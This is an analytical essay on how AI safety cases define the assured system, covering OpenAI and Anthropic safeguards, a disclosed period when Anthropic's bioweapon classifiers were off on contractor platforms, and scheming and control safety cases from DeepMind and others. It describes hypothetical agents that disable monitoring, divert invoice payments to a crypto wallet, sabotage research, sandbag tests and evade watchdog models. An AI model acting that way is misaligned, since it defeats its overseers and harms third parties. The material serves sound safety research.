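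Reporting capability and safeguards separately means that a good classifier cannot lower a model's capability rating, so the danger stays on record and someone can reassess it if the classifier fails. But both reports can be accurate and still describe different deployments. For instance, the safeguards might have been tested on the chat product while the dangerous capability is easiest to use through the API.

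The required strength of the safeguards is less clear. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A review from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the document included little about the level of assurance and was therefore a weak commitment. The review also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to models at the Critical level.

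In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

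The new measures apply before a model is released as a product. OpenAI had not been monitoring every training and research run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment", which would extend the protected object to include the model during training as well as the released product.

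### One model in two configurations

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one set of weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for the public, while Mythos went first to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
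|---|---|---|
| Users | General public | Vetted partners |
| Safeguards | Extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics | Relevant safeguards lifted |
| Performance on cyber tasks | Similar to the older Claude Opus 4.8 | Far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development |
| Main protection against misuse | Blocking dangerous requests | Choosing who gets access |

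Anthropic's cyber claim for Fable has nearly the same aim as the example by Clymer and colleagues. Fable's weights are much more capable than Opus 4.8, but its classifiers detect cyber requests and route them to that weaker model. The protected product should be about as dangerous as Opus 4.8. The claim depends on the classifiers, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

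Fable as served therefore contains two models, and how they are combined depends on the interface. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a request that triggers one of these classifiers goes automatically to the latest Opus model, and the user is notified. A programmer using the main API gets a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up or opted into a fallback. In some other interfaces, nobody can turn the fallback off. Because the apps fall back to the latest Opus model, Anthropic could change what Fable's users receive without changing the Fable model itself.

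Access limits are also a safeguard, so even Mythos as served is more than the bare model. But a safety case for Mythos would have to differ from one for Fable, showing that Anthropic picks trustworthy partners and that those partners keep their access secure. Red-teaming Fable's classifiers can't establish either.

For known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's claim covers the model together with its protections. Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and says that its protections make the resulting risk low but not negligible. For novel weapons, the claim is about the model's capability. Anthropic judges that Mythos falls short of its threshold, which is substituting for scarce world-class expertise, but calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

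In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed defences against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise.

Anthropic also believes that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that a determined state would have a significant chance of gaining access to those abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A safety case that considered only novices would therefore be inadequate for this model. Anthropic concludes overall that the risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons is low, though higher than for any of its previous models. This conclusion covers the development and deployment of the model as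 a whole, so it applies to both configurations and to theft.

Anthropic also tested a third version of the model, which no customer can use. This was an earlier snapshot that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic used it for the expert red-teaming, the trials with human participants and the automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic did not directly compare this snapshot with the final Mythos 5, but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. In a safety case, that expectation would be the side-claim connecting the test results to the released model.

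Fable has extra safeguards, but it is not the safer configuration in every respect. Because anyone can use it, Anthropic had to consider two more ways a misaligned model could do harm, by undermining research at other AI developers and decisions in major governments. Limiting access may help more against these risks than blocking questions about biology.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

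A claim about the model with its safeguards is true only where the safeguards are running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that for most of a year the company was wrong about where its safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not protect any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, and without logs nobody reviewed suspicious conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The gap closed before the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it affected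 only earlier models.

Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. They had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

After finding the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the human users had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

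This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations, since staff read only 92 of them. It is not evidence that the arrangement was safe, because the lack of harm may only mean that no attacker applied for a job.

The same platforms had a second failure. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. This route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

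An evaluation like the one Clymer and colleagues propose would have missed the larger gap. Their red team attacks the protected assistant, and might have correctly reported that getting past the classifiers takes months. For a contractor, $E(r)$ would have been the time needed to get hired plus any delay caused by the model's own refusals. The time needed to get hired doesn't grow with the number of requests.

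The promise to respond within a month would not have helped much either. That month starts when the developer identifies a problem, and Anthropic had little chance of identifying one with the logging off. In the paper's simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the safeguards failed. Eleven months is much longer than that, though the comparison is loose because the simulation gives every novice a working jailbreak.

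Mowshowitz concludes from the incident that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had used a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a jailbreak to get through them. Developers and outside testers put a lot of effort into jailbreaks, but checking for unprotected routes requires different, more routine evidence.

A safety case for a model as served should list every route people use to reach the model and show that the safeguards work on each one. Any route without safeguards needs its own argument. The developer could send a harmless test message, designed to trigger the classifier, through every route and check that it was blocked and logged. It could also compare the number of conversations on each route with the number of classifier records. On the feedback platforms, this comparison would have shown millions of conversations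 and no records.

The names companies give their deployments can obscure a route to the model. Anthropic labeled traffic from 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors "internal use", but most readers would not think of those people as internal. Google's definitions limit internal deployment to Google employees, so contractors at outside vendors would presumably count as external users, and their access would be much too wide to count as a small private release.

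The incident shows that "the model with its safeguards" described in a safety case can differ from the system that tens of thousands of people are using. It does not show that the classifiers themselves were weak, or that developers should go back to making claims about the model alone.

Anthropic replies that the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it accepts the wider criticism. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also thinks that, given this discovery, there are more likely to be similar problems it doesn't know about. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps.

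Some ways of accessing a model deliberately have weaker safeguards. After separate incidents in cyber testing, Anthropic asked in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards commit to a set of best practices. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

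## Claims about a model used inside the company that built it

Safety cases about misaligned models, whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended, tend to cover one particular use of the model, often inside the company that built it. The harm a misaligned model could do depends on its access, because it would have to act itself, whereas a person who misuses a model supplies the bad intentions and usually does much of the work. The same weights might be almost harmless in a chat window and very dangerous with permission to change the company's code.

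Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. A scheming model may behave well while someone is watching. Several of the scenarios that worry them happen before public release. A model doing research for its developer could switch off its own monitoring, plant bad examples in its successor's training data, or produce subtly flawed safety research. A safety case that started at public release would come too late to address these scenarios.

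When the AI Security Institute planned its first sketches on loss of control in 2024, it quoted a British military standard under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The sketches that followed describe the environment in much more detail than the cyber template does.

### An agent that makes training data

Balesni and colleagues break the risk into three factors:

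$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

"Harm" here means an unacceptable outcome at any point in the system's life. A developer can try to show that any of the factors is small. It could argue that the model can't scheme, that it isn't inclined to, or that its scheming wouldn't cause harm because the model is too weak or safeguards would stop it. Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind claims about inclination was too immature to be the main support for a safety case.

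The first factor depends on the deployment as well as the model, because their definitions classify scheming by how easily an overseer could spot the reasoning behind it. The reasoning is "visible" if it appears plainly in the model's output, and "hidden" if the model can do it without producing anything that people can see in the current deployment. Reasoning in an unmonitored scratchpad, where the model writes out its thoughts, counts as hidden. So a developer that stops monitoring the scratchpad makes the model capable of hidden scheming without changing its weights.

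The worked example is an imaginary agent that prepares datasets for fine-tuning other models, which the developer supplies to partner companies. One dataset might teach a model to turn invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. It can run any code in its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), call other models, and use the company's code repositories and staff chat. It does not have unrestricted internet access, and only a limited number of employees can use it. The top claim is that deploying this agent poses no unacceptable risk during its one-year lifetime.

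Because the agent's access is so specific, the threat can be described concretely. The agent could alter payment details in a small share of the invoices, so that a partner's model later sends money to a cryptocurrency wallet the agent controls. It could create the wallet offline, and the credentials would stay in its logs, where later copies of the agent might find them. The safety of the deployment therefore depends partly on which people and AI systems can read old logs.

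The agent is internal only in that employees operate it. The victims in this scenario would be the partner company and the people it was supposed to pay, so a safety case about internal use still has to cover what happens to the agent's output outside the company.

The example's imagined test results support neither kind of inability argument. The model does well on tests of visible scheming, and when testers tell it to carry out the payment attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time. The developer must therefore rely on measures around the agent. The AI control sketch from AISI researchers, which Feakins and colleagues cite, also takes this approach, and the system it assures is an internal agent together with its monitoring.

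### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an even more restricted setting, in which the system is two copies of a slightly superhuman model, both helping with AI research inside the company that built it.

One copy of the model works as an agent in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, and it has a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, to do work that would take people one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The other copy, the "oracle", discusses research plans with staff but cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. Questions that call for value judgements are out of scope.

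The sketch defines the system as two copies of the model, an agent and an oracle, but argues only that the agent is safe. The oracle needs its own safety argument, covering dangers such as manipulating or blackmailing researchers. The developer also has to show that the two copies together are no riskier than each one separately, since they might secretly coordinate.

The developer trains the model through debate. Two AI debaters argue over an answer, a model of human judgement picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. In the version the sketch has in mind, one debater breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The hope is that people can judge the small claims reliably even when the whole answer is beyond them. The safety case then makes four claims:

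1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that point, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
3. During deployment, its error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. In this setting, an agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim depends on continued training. Debate checks every answer and action during deployment, and the developer regularly retrains the model with the same rewards as before. The safety case therefore covers both the changing model and the process that retrains it. If the company stopped the training, the safety case would fail even though the model itself had not changed.

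The fourth claim requires a setting that tolerates some errors. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake, where $\rho$ is the most harm a single decision can do and $k$ is the delay before retraining. To be cautious, they assume every error is as bad as possible. They then ask how many bad actions, $Z$, the agent would have to take to sabotage a piece of research without the checks catching it.

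If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, about ten of them would be bad. That is far too few if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but the claim fails if sabotage takes only one. If the resets don't work properly and bad actions can build up across runs, the agent could reach 50 after about five runs. The safety claim therefore covers the resets as well as the agent and its training.

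Continued training also creates a problem for the fourth claim. A model that keeps learning may discover actions that are more harmful, and would then need fewer of them. The sketch lists this as a defeater.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. One major gap is that nobody knows how to guarantee that the debaters are trying their best, since a debater might avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. They also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. The sketch may be more useful for early systems doing safety research under tight restrictions, but it would be of little help to a developer that wanted to use the same model as an ordinary coding assistant.

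### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Both of those systems are imaginary. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published in May 2025 by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a scheming safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim in its diagram is that "AI model X", in "deployment Y", would be incapable of causing severe harm even if it had misaligned goals.

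The argument uses two abilities. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the deployment setting. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. The reasoning goes:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness *and* stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
- The model lacks one *or* the other.
- Therefore it cannot cause severe harm.

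Phuong and colleagues considered the harm a model could do by sabotaging code, research or the company's decisions. They judged how much stealth this would take by comparing the model with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. They tested situational awareness with eleven tasks and stealth with five. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both sets, and they concluded that it was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming.

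They expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. Six months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the same approach to the next major model, which solved three of the eleven awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks. (The report elsewhere gives the number of stealth tasks as five.) Google DeepMind judged that this model, too, lacked the necessary abilities.

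This argument depends on oversight, even though it is supposed to be an inability argument, which should hold without any safeguards. The model needs great stealth to commit sabotage only because people are watching it, and without them a clumsy attempt might succeed. The system the argument assures is therefore the model plus the people who supervise it, and the strength of the claim depends on how well they do so.

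### What six outside reviewers could not find

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the case using Assurance 2.0, a safety-engineering method that aims for enough confidence that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the bias of people defending their own work. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but had little other contact with them.

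The reviewers wanted a system model, meaning a description of the assured system's parts and how they interact. Was "AI model X" only the language model, or did it also include a scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails? They found no answer in the paper, so they built a system model of their own with eleven components:

- the person who sets the task and the person who reviews the work;
- the scaffold, the software that assembles prompts, and the memory;
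- the language model;
- access rules, monitors, logs and emergency procedures;
- the gateway through which the model uses tools.

The reviewers say Google DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. This is a little too strong, at least for later tests, because the company ran Gemini 3 Pro with scaffolds that helped it plan and reflect. But a scaffold built for a test may be very different from the one employees use. The reviewers also point out that most of the awareness tasks took place in a single session. An agent with a memory could learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

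The other components can supply abilities the model lacks. A prompt or an internal document may state where the model is running, so the model doesn't have to work this out. A scaffold can combine file reads, configuration changes and calls to other software into a harmful sequence, even though each step looks innocent to a monitor. The whole agent might therefore have enough stealth and situational awareness to cause harm, even if the language model fails every test of both.

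The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome, Gmail and a large cloud business. They also did not know which teams would use the model, how many copies would run, or who would oversee them. Safety engineers normally demand stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe, affect more people or be harder to control. A model that helps a few researchers plan experiments needs a much weaker safety case than one that can change the software on billions of phones.

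In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a Google engineer lets a coding agent modify a live service. The agent's change passes the automatic checks and a colleague approves it, but the new settings later bring down cloud systems that airlines and hospitals rely on. To cause this outage, the agent needs to be able to write code. Stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't required.

The case is about scheming, but its top claim does not mention scheming, so this scenario can count against it even if the model does not scheme. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. If so, the claim depends heavily on oversight that the paper describes only in general terms.

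Google has since made stealth and situational awareness a Tracked Capability Level, so its rules on high-risk internal deployments now apply to models that reach that level.

### Moderate and weak confirmation

The reviewers also tried to judge how strongly the test results supported each claim. They asked how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim is false})}$$

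If a reader is 50% confident in a claim, the result should raise that confidence to about 83% if this ratio is 5, but only to 60% if it is 1.5. These numbers are illustrative. The reviewers gave verbal ratings because they thought any numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

For both stealth and situational awareness, one assessment found moderate confirmation of the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the ability on Google DeepMind's tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the ability in the form that would matter in a real deployment. A model might fail the tests because it lacks the ability, or because the tests left out the prompts, memory and tools that would supply it.

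In CAE terms, the weak step is a substitution. The tests support a claim about the model in a test environment, but the top claim is about the model in deployment Y. Because deployment Y is not described, nobody can say how similar it is to the test environment. The reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them look closely at the evidence, but they did not think the ratings themselves were directly useful.

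### Two costly accidents

The comparison with employees assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues offer two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system caused severe harm without exceptional stealth when the usual checks failed.

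Knight Capital is a weaker example than CrowdStrike. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm for this case, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the $1 billion threshold.

These accidents are still relevant to Google DeepMind's case, which is about deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur could submit a change that looks like an ordinary mistake. It would have to know which change would do the damage. It would also need stealth to avoid blame and try again, but might need very little to cause a single severe incident.

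Access matters more, because both companies had a route by which one bad change could reach live systems almost at once. The agent in the sealed datacentre has no such route, but a coding agent at Google might. The accidents therefore refute the general assumption about human oversight, but a narrower version might hold for a deployment that keeps the model away from live systems.

### Which objections a clearer boundary would answer

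The paper does not define the system or its deployment. If Google DeepMind specified both precisely, that would resolve some of the reviewers' objections but not others.

| Objection | Would a stated boundary answer it? |
|---|---|
| The tests left out the scaffold, tools and memory that staff use | Yes, if Google DeepMind tested the whole agent or limited its claim to what it tested |
| "Internal deployment" could mean all of Google | Yes |
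| Nobody has shown that the oversight works | Partly; the company would still need evidence about the overseers |
| Accidents show that ordinary oversight can miss severe harm | Partly, if the model had no access to critical systems |
| The model may have underperformed on purpose | No |
| The tests are too narrow, with few human results for comparison | No |
| "Severe harm" has no definition | No |

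Google DeepMind could accurately limit its claim to say that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little stealth or situational awareness in a particular test scaffold. That would answer the objection about scaffolds, but a manager could no longer use the claim to decide whether to give the model to Google's engineers.

Deliberate underperformance is probably the most serious of the objections that would remain even if the deployment were described precisely. The reviewers found no measures against it. In the example by Balesni and colleagues, the developer fine-tunes the model on half of the test tasks and then tests it on the other half, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. This works only if the model can't resist the fine-tuning. Another objection that would remain is that, in the reviewers' judgment, the eleven awareness tasks amount to only about three distinct tests, since nine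 of them check essentially the same thing.

The reviewers list twenty defeaters and credit Google DeepMind with already identifying ten of them. Those ten include the possibilities that an AI acts too fast for its overseers, that commercial pressure weakens oversight, and that the tests are too hard or too specific. None of the ten concerns which components make up the system. Five of the ten that the reviewers added are about what the prompts, memory, tools or permissions around the model might contribute. The review's main addition was therefore to question the boundary of the system, which Google DeepMind had largely taken for granted in its own list.

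### What can be said for the case

The reviewers could make this criticism because Google DeepMind published its argument in a structured form, released its tests and listed doubts about its own reasoning. They call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and they say its gaps reflect the state of the field as a whole.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the case was meant to justify a deployment or was only exploratory research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but Google DeepMind's framework at the time described this approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards they would expect of a deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper.

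Google DeepMind still called the approach exploratory in its report on Gemini 3 Pro and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk, but it did use the argument. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Separately, outside testers judged the model unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe on its own by sabotaging AI research during internal deployment.

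## Claims about everything a developer deploys

Google DeepMind's six reviewers had to write their own description of the system because the company had not published one. In the 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, describing the system is the developer's first task. They want to assure the "AI macrosystem", which includes all the AI models, other software and people that a developer proposes to deploy together, rather than one model in one role.

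Their example is OpenAI's service at the time, including the millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who reviewed flagged outputs, and the protocols for changing the scope of the deployment. The macrosystem includes anything the AI systems need in order to work or to be safe, so a rule about who can shut a model down is a component, just as a classifier is.

### The boundary, the setting and the window

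The deployment setting is the environment that the macrosystem interacts with, including users, online services and physical infrastructure. The deployment window is the period during which the macrosystem operates there. A developer needs a new assessment to extend the window, much as companies in other industries have to renew their certificates.

The top claim is that the AI systems a developer deploys are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specified setting during a specified period. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of a limit on that probability, and billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples of a catastrophe. The cause can be human misuse, an AI system acting by itself, or both. Google DeepMind's framework has separate categories for misuse and misalignment, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objected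 that it did not cover combinations of the two.

The developer with a chat product, an API and a software firm as a customer would divide things up roughly like this:

| Item | Place in the framework |
|---|---|
| Every instance of the model, including those the developer's staff use | Macrosystem |
| The classifier, and the people who review what it flags | Macrosystem |
| The developer's own scaffolds | Macrosystem |
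| Users, websites and the software firm's servers | Deployment setting |
| The firm's compliance with the terms of service | An assumption the developer must justify |
| A stolen copy of the model | Outside the macrosystem, but any catastrophe it causes still counts |

The firm's coding agent is hard to place in the table because its model instances belong to the macrosystem, but the firm wrote the scaffold and decides what the agent can do on the firm's servers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to describe how their models are scaffolded, but the developer of this model may not know how the firm scaffolded it.

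The definition of causing a catastrophe covers stolen copies. It requires that the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems that "are part of or originate from" the macrosystem. The developer no longer deploys a copy running on a thief's computer, but that copy did originate in the macrosystem. The developer therefore has to account for some systems it can no longer monitor or switch off.

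Read literally, the top claim covers only catastrophes that happen during the window. If someone stole the weights in the window's last week and used them to cause a catastrophe six months later, the claim would still be true. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by having developers list more specific unacceptable outcomes, such as weights leaving the company's servers. The theft would then make the safety case's claim false on the day it happened.

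The developer must also decide how long the window lasts. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found no good justification for the period it was supposed to cover. They pointed out that some abilities that would invalidate the case, such as situational awareness, also make a product more useful, so the company would be working to improve them. They wanted the case to specify which observed behaviours would invalidate it. A fixed window is still better than none, because it forces someone to review the case again.

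### Six steps

The framework is modelled on methods such as Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and trace the consequences. It has six steps:

1. Define the macrosystem and the deployment decision, such as giving 1,000 beta users access through a chat console.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes, replacing "won't cause a catastrophe" with particular events.
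3. Justify the deployment assumptions, which are claims that don't depend on how the AI systems behave. One example is that outsiders can't steal the weights without help from AI.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems, which are small groups of AI systems, people and other software.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome without meaningful help from the others.
6. Assess the risk that subsystems cause one by interacting.

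A typical subsystem is an agent together with a "watchdog" model that monitors its outputs. To test it, the developer estimates how likely it is that both models, only the agent, only the watchdog, or neither will behave as intended. It then assumes that any model that doesn't behave as intended will pursue its best strategy for causing harm. If the watchdog is reliable and the agent isn't, the developer tests whether the agent can get past the watchdog. If neither is reliable, the two might work together.

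Clymer and colleagues treat the conduct of firms with fine-tuning access as a deployment assumption, alongside the security of the weights. Auditors can test security by attacking the servers, but they cannot test in advance whether every customer will keep to its contract. A breach of contract could also change the macrosystem. If a firm fine-tunes away the model's refusals and the developer hosts the result, one of the developer's own components behaves differently from the one it tested.

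### Adding up the risk

The simplest way to combine the subsystems is to assume that each of $n$ subsystems has the same independent probability $p$ of causing an unacceptable outcome. The probability that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a developer deploys a million subsystems, each with an independent one-in-a-million risk, the total risk is about 63%. To bring the total below 0.1%, the developer would have to show that each subsystem's risk was under about one in a billion, which is far beyond what testing could establish.

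Clymer and colleagues call this model naive. They say there are several reasons to reject it but explain only one, which is that developers can react to failed attempts. If a company catches an agent competently trying to copy its weights off the server, it will probably watch all similar agents more closely, making later attempts less likely to work.

Instances of one model also share the same weights and so probably the same flaws. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw gives each instance a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the outcome. Each instance's overall chance is still one in a million, but the chance that at least one instance causes the outcome falls from 63% to about 0.1%, because 99.9% of the time there is no flaw. If there is a flaw, about a thousand instances fail. For the same risk per instance, shared flaws therefore make failures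 rarer but much larger. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, considers such correlated failures a new problem for managers, because a workforce of independently minded people has no equivalent.

The alternative model depends on the developer's response policy, meaning what it does after catching an attempt. Clymer and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example. After one clear and competent attempt, the developer takes all its AI systems offline until evaluators approve the safety case again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. For AI systems acting without malicious users, the risk is roughly

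$$P(\text{any competent attempt}) \times P(\text{success comes before detection})$$

Let $s$ be the probability that an attempt succeeds and $c$ the probability that the developer catches it. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and another can follow. If attempts continue until one succeeds or the developer catches one, the probability that success comes first is

$$s+(1-s-c)s+(1-s-c)^2s+\dots=\frac{s}{s+c}$$

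With illustrative values of 0.001 for $s$ and 0.099 for $c$, success comes first 1% of the time. If there is a 5% chance of any competent attempt during the window, the risk is $0.05 \times 0.01$, or 0.05%. That is half the example threshold of 0.1%, and the remaining 0.05% has to cover misuse, theft of the weights and everything that subsystems might do together.

The number of subsystems no longer appears in the formula, although it still affects the chance that any of them makes an attempt.

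### Where independence fails

The formula treats attempts as independent, but Clymer and colleagues say they aren't. An AI system that fails unnoticed may learn about the controls and do better next time. In the example, nine out of ten attempts fail unnoticed, which gives the system many chances to learn. If learning raised the chance of success to 0.01 and lowered the chance of detection to 0.09, the system would succeed before being detected 10% of the time, and the total risk would be 0.5%, five times the threshold.

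The proposed remedy is to give the AI systems a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed. That number is hard to choose because, with the original values, an average of ten attempts take place before one succeeds or the developer catches one, but about 4% of the time at least 30 attempts would fail unnoticed first.

Attempts might also happen at the same time, in which case the response policy helps little. If 100 instances each make one attempt before the developer can react, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. If the chance of this happening at all is again 5%, the overall risk is nearly 0.5%. The developer would probably catch about ten of the attempts, but possibly too late.

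The model also depends on the developer actually taking everything offline. Clymer and colleagues admit that a shutdown could do great damage once hospitals or electricity grids depend on the systems. A company's promise to shut its models down therefore becomes less believable as they are more widely used, and wider use also means that more instances could fail.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They consider three timing problems for the claim that the company could take the agent down: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's abilities during the period, and code already in finished products. The third is a problem because switching off the agent would not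 remove its code from robots that customers already own.

### Harms that no component causes alone

The best argument for assessing the whole macrosystem is that some harms come from how its parts work together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence. It compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in two settings, an AI consultancy that proposed business solutions and an AI software team that built products. The teams were better at achieving the business goals but worse at following the specifications for how they should behave.

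Their reading of the transcripts points to two causes. Agents working on a narrow part of the problem dropped the ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that didn't.

This result widens the range of interactions a developer has to consider. Clymer and colleagues were mainly worried about AI systems deliberately acting together, or a jailbreak or dangerous idea spreading from one system to another. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, dividing up the work and coordinating badly seem to have been enough to cause the problem. A developer that had shown none of its agents was scheming would still have this problem.

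However, breaking a behaviour specification on a business task is much less serious than a catastrophe. The experiments also support assessing a smaller unit than the macrosystem. A team of agents is small enough to be one subsystem, so the developer could test it as a unit without assessing everything else it deploys.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue mathematically that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. For example, one agent might write scripts to a shared folder but never run them, while another runs whatever it finds there but writes nothing. If the folder starts empty, neither can do any harm alone, but together they might run a harmful script. A developer therefore can't establish that a macrosystem is safe from good results for its subsystems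 alone.

Franco and Gershenson suggest treating all the agents as one bigger agent, but the problem is still hard. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will run a dangerous program on a given input. If memory and running time are limited, the question is computable but generally intractable. These results cover every possible agent, whereas a safety case concerns one actual macrosystem and only has to show that the risk is low enough. The theorems therefore rule out a general method of proof, but not good evidence about that one system.

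### Too large to test

The main objection is that nobody has a good way to test something as large as a macrosystem. Clymer and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their safety arguments suit a single AI system or a small collection but are generally impractical for a large collection. For example, to make a control argument for a thousand AI systems, a developer might have to train them all to cooperate in taking over a mock AI company.

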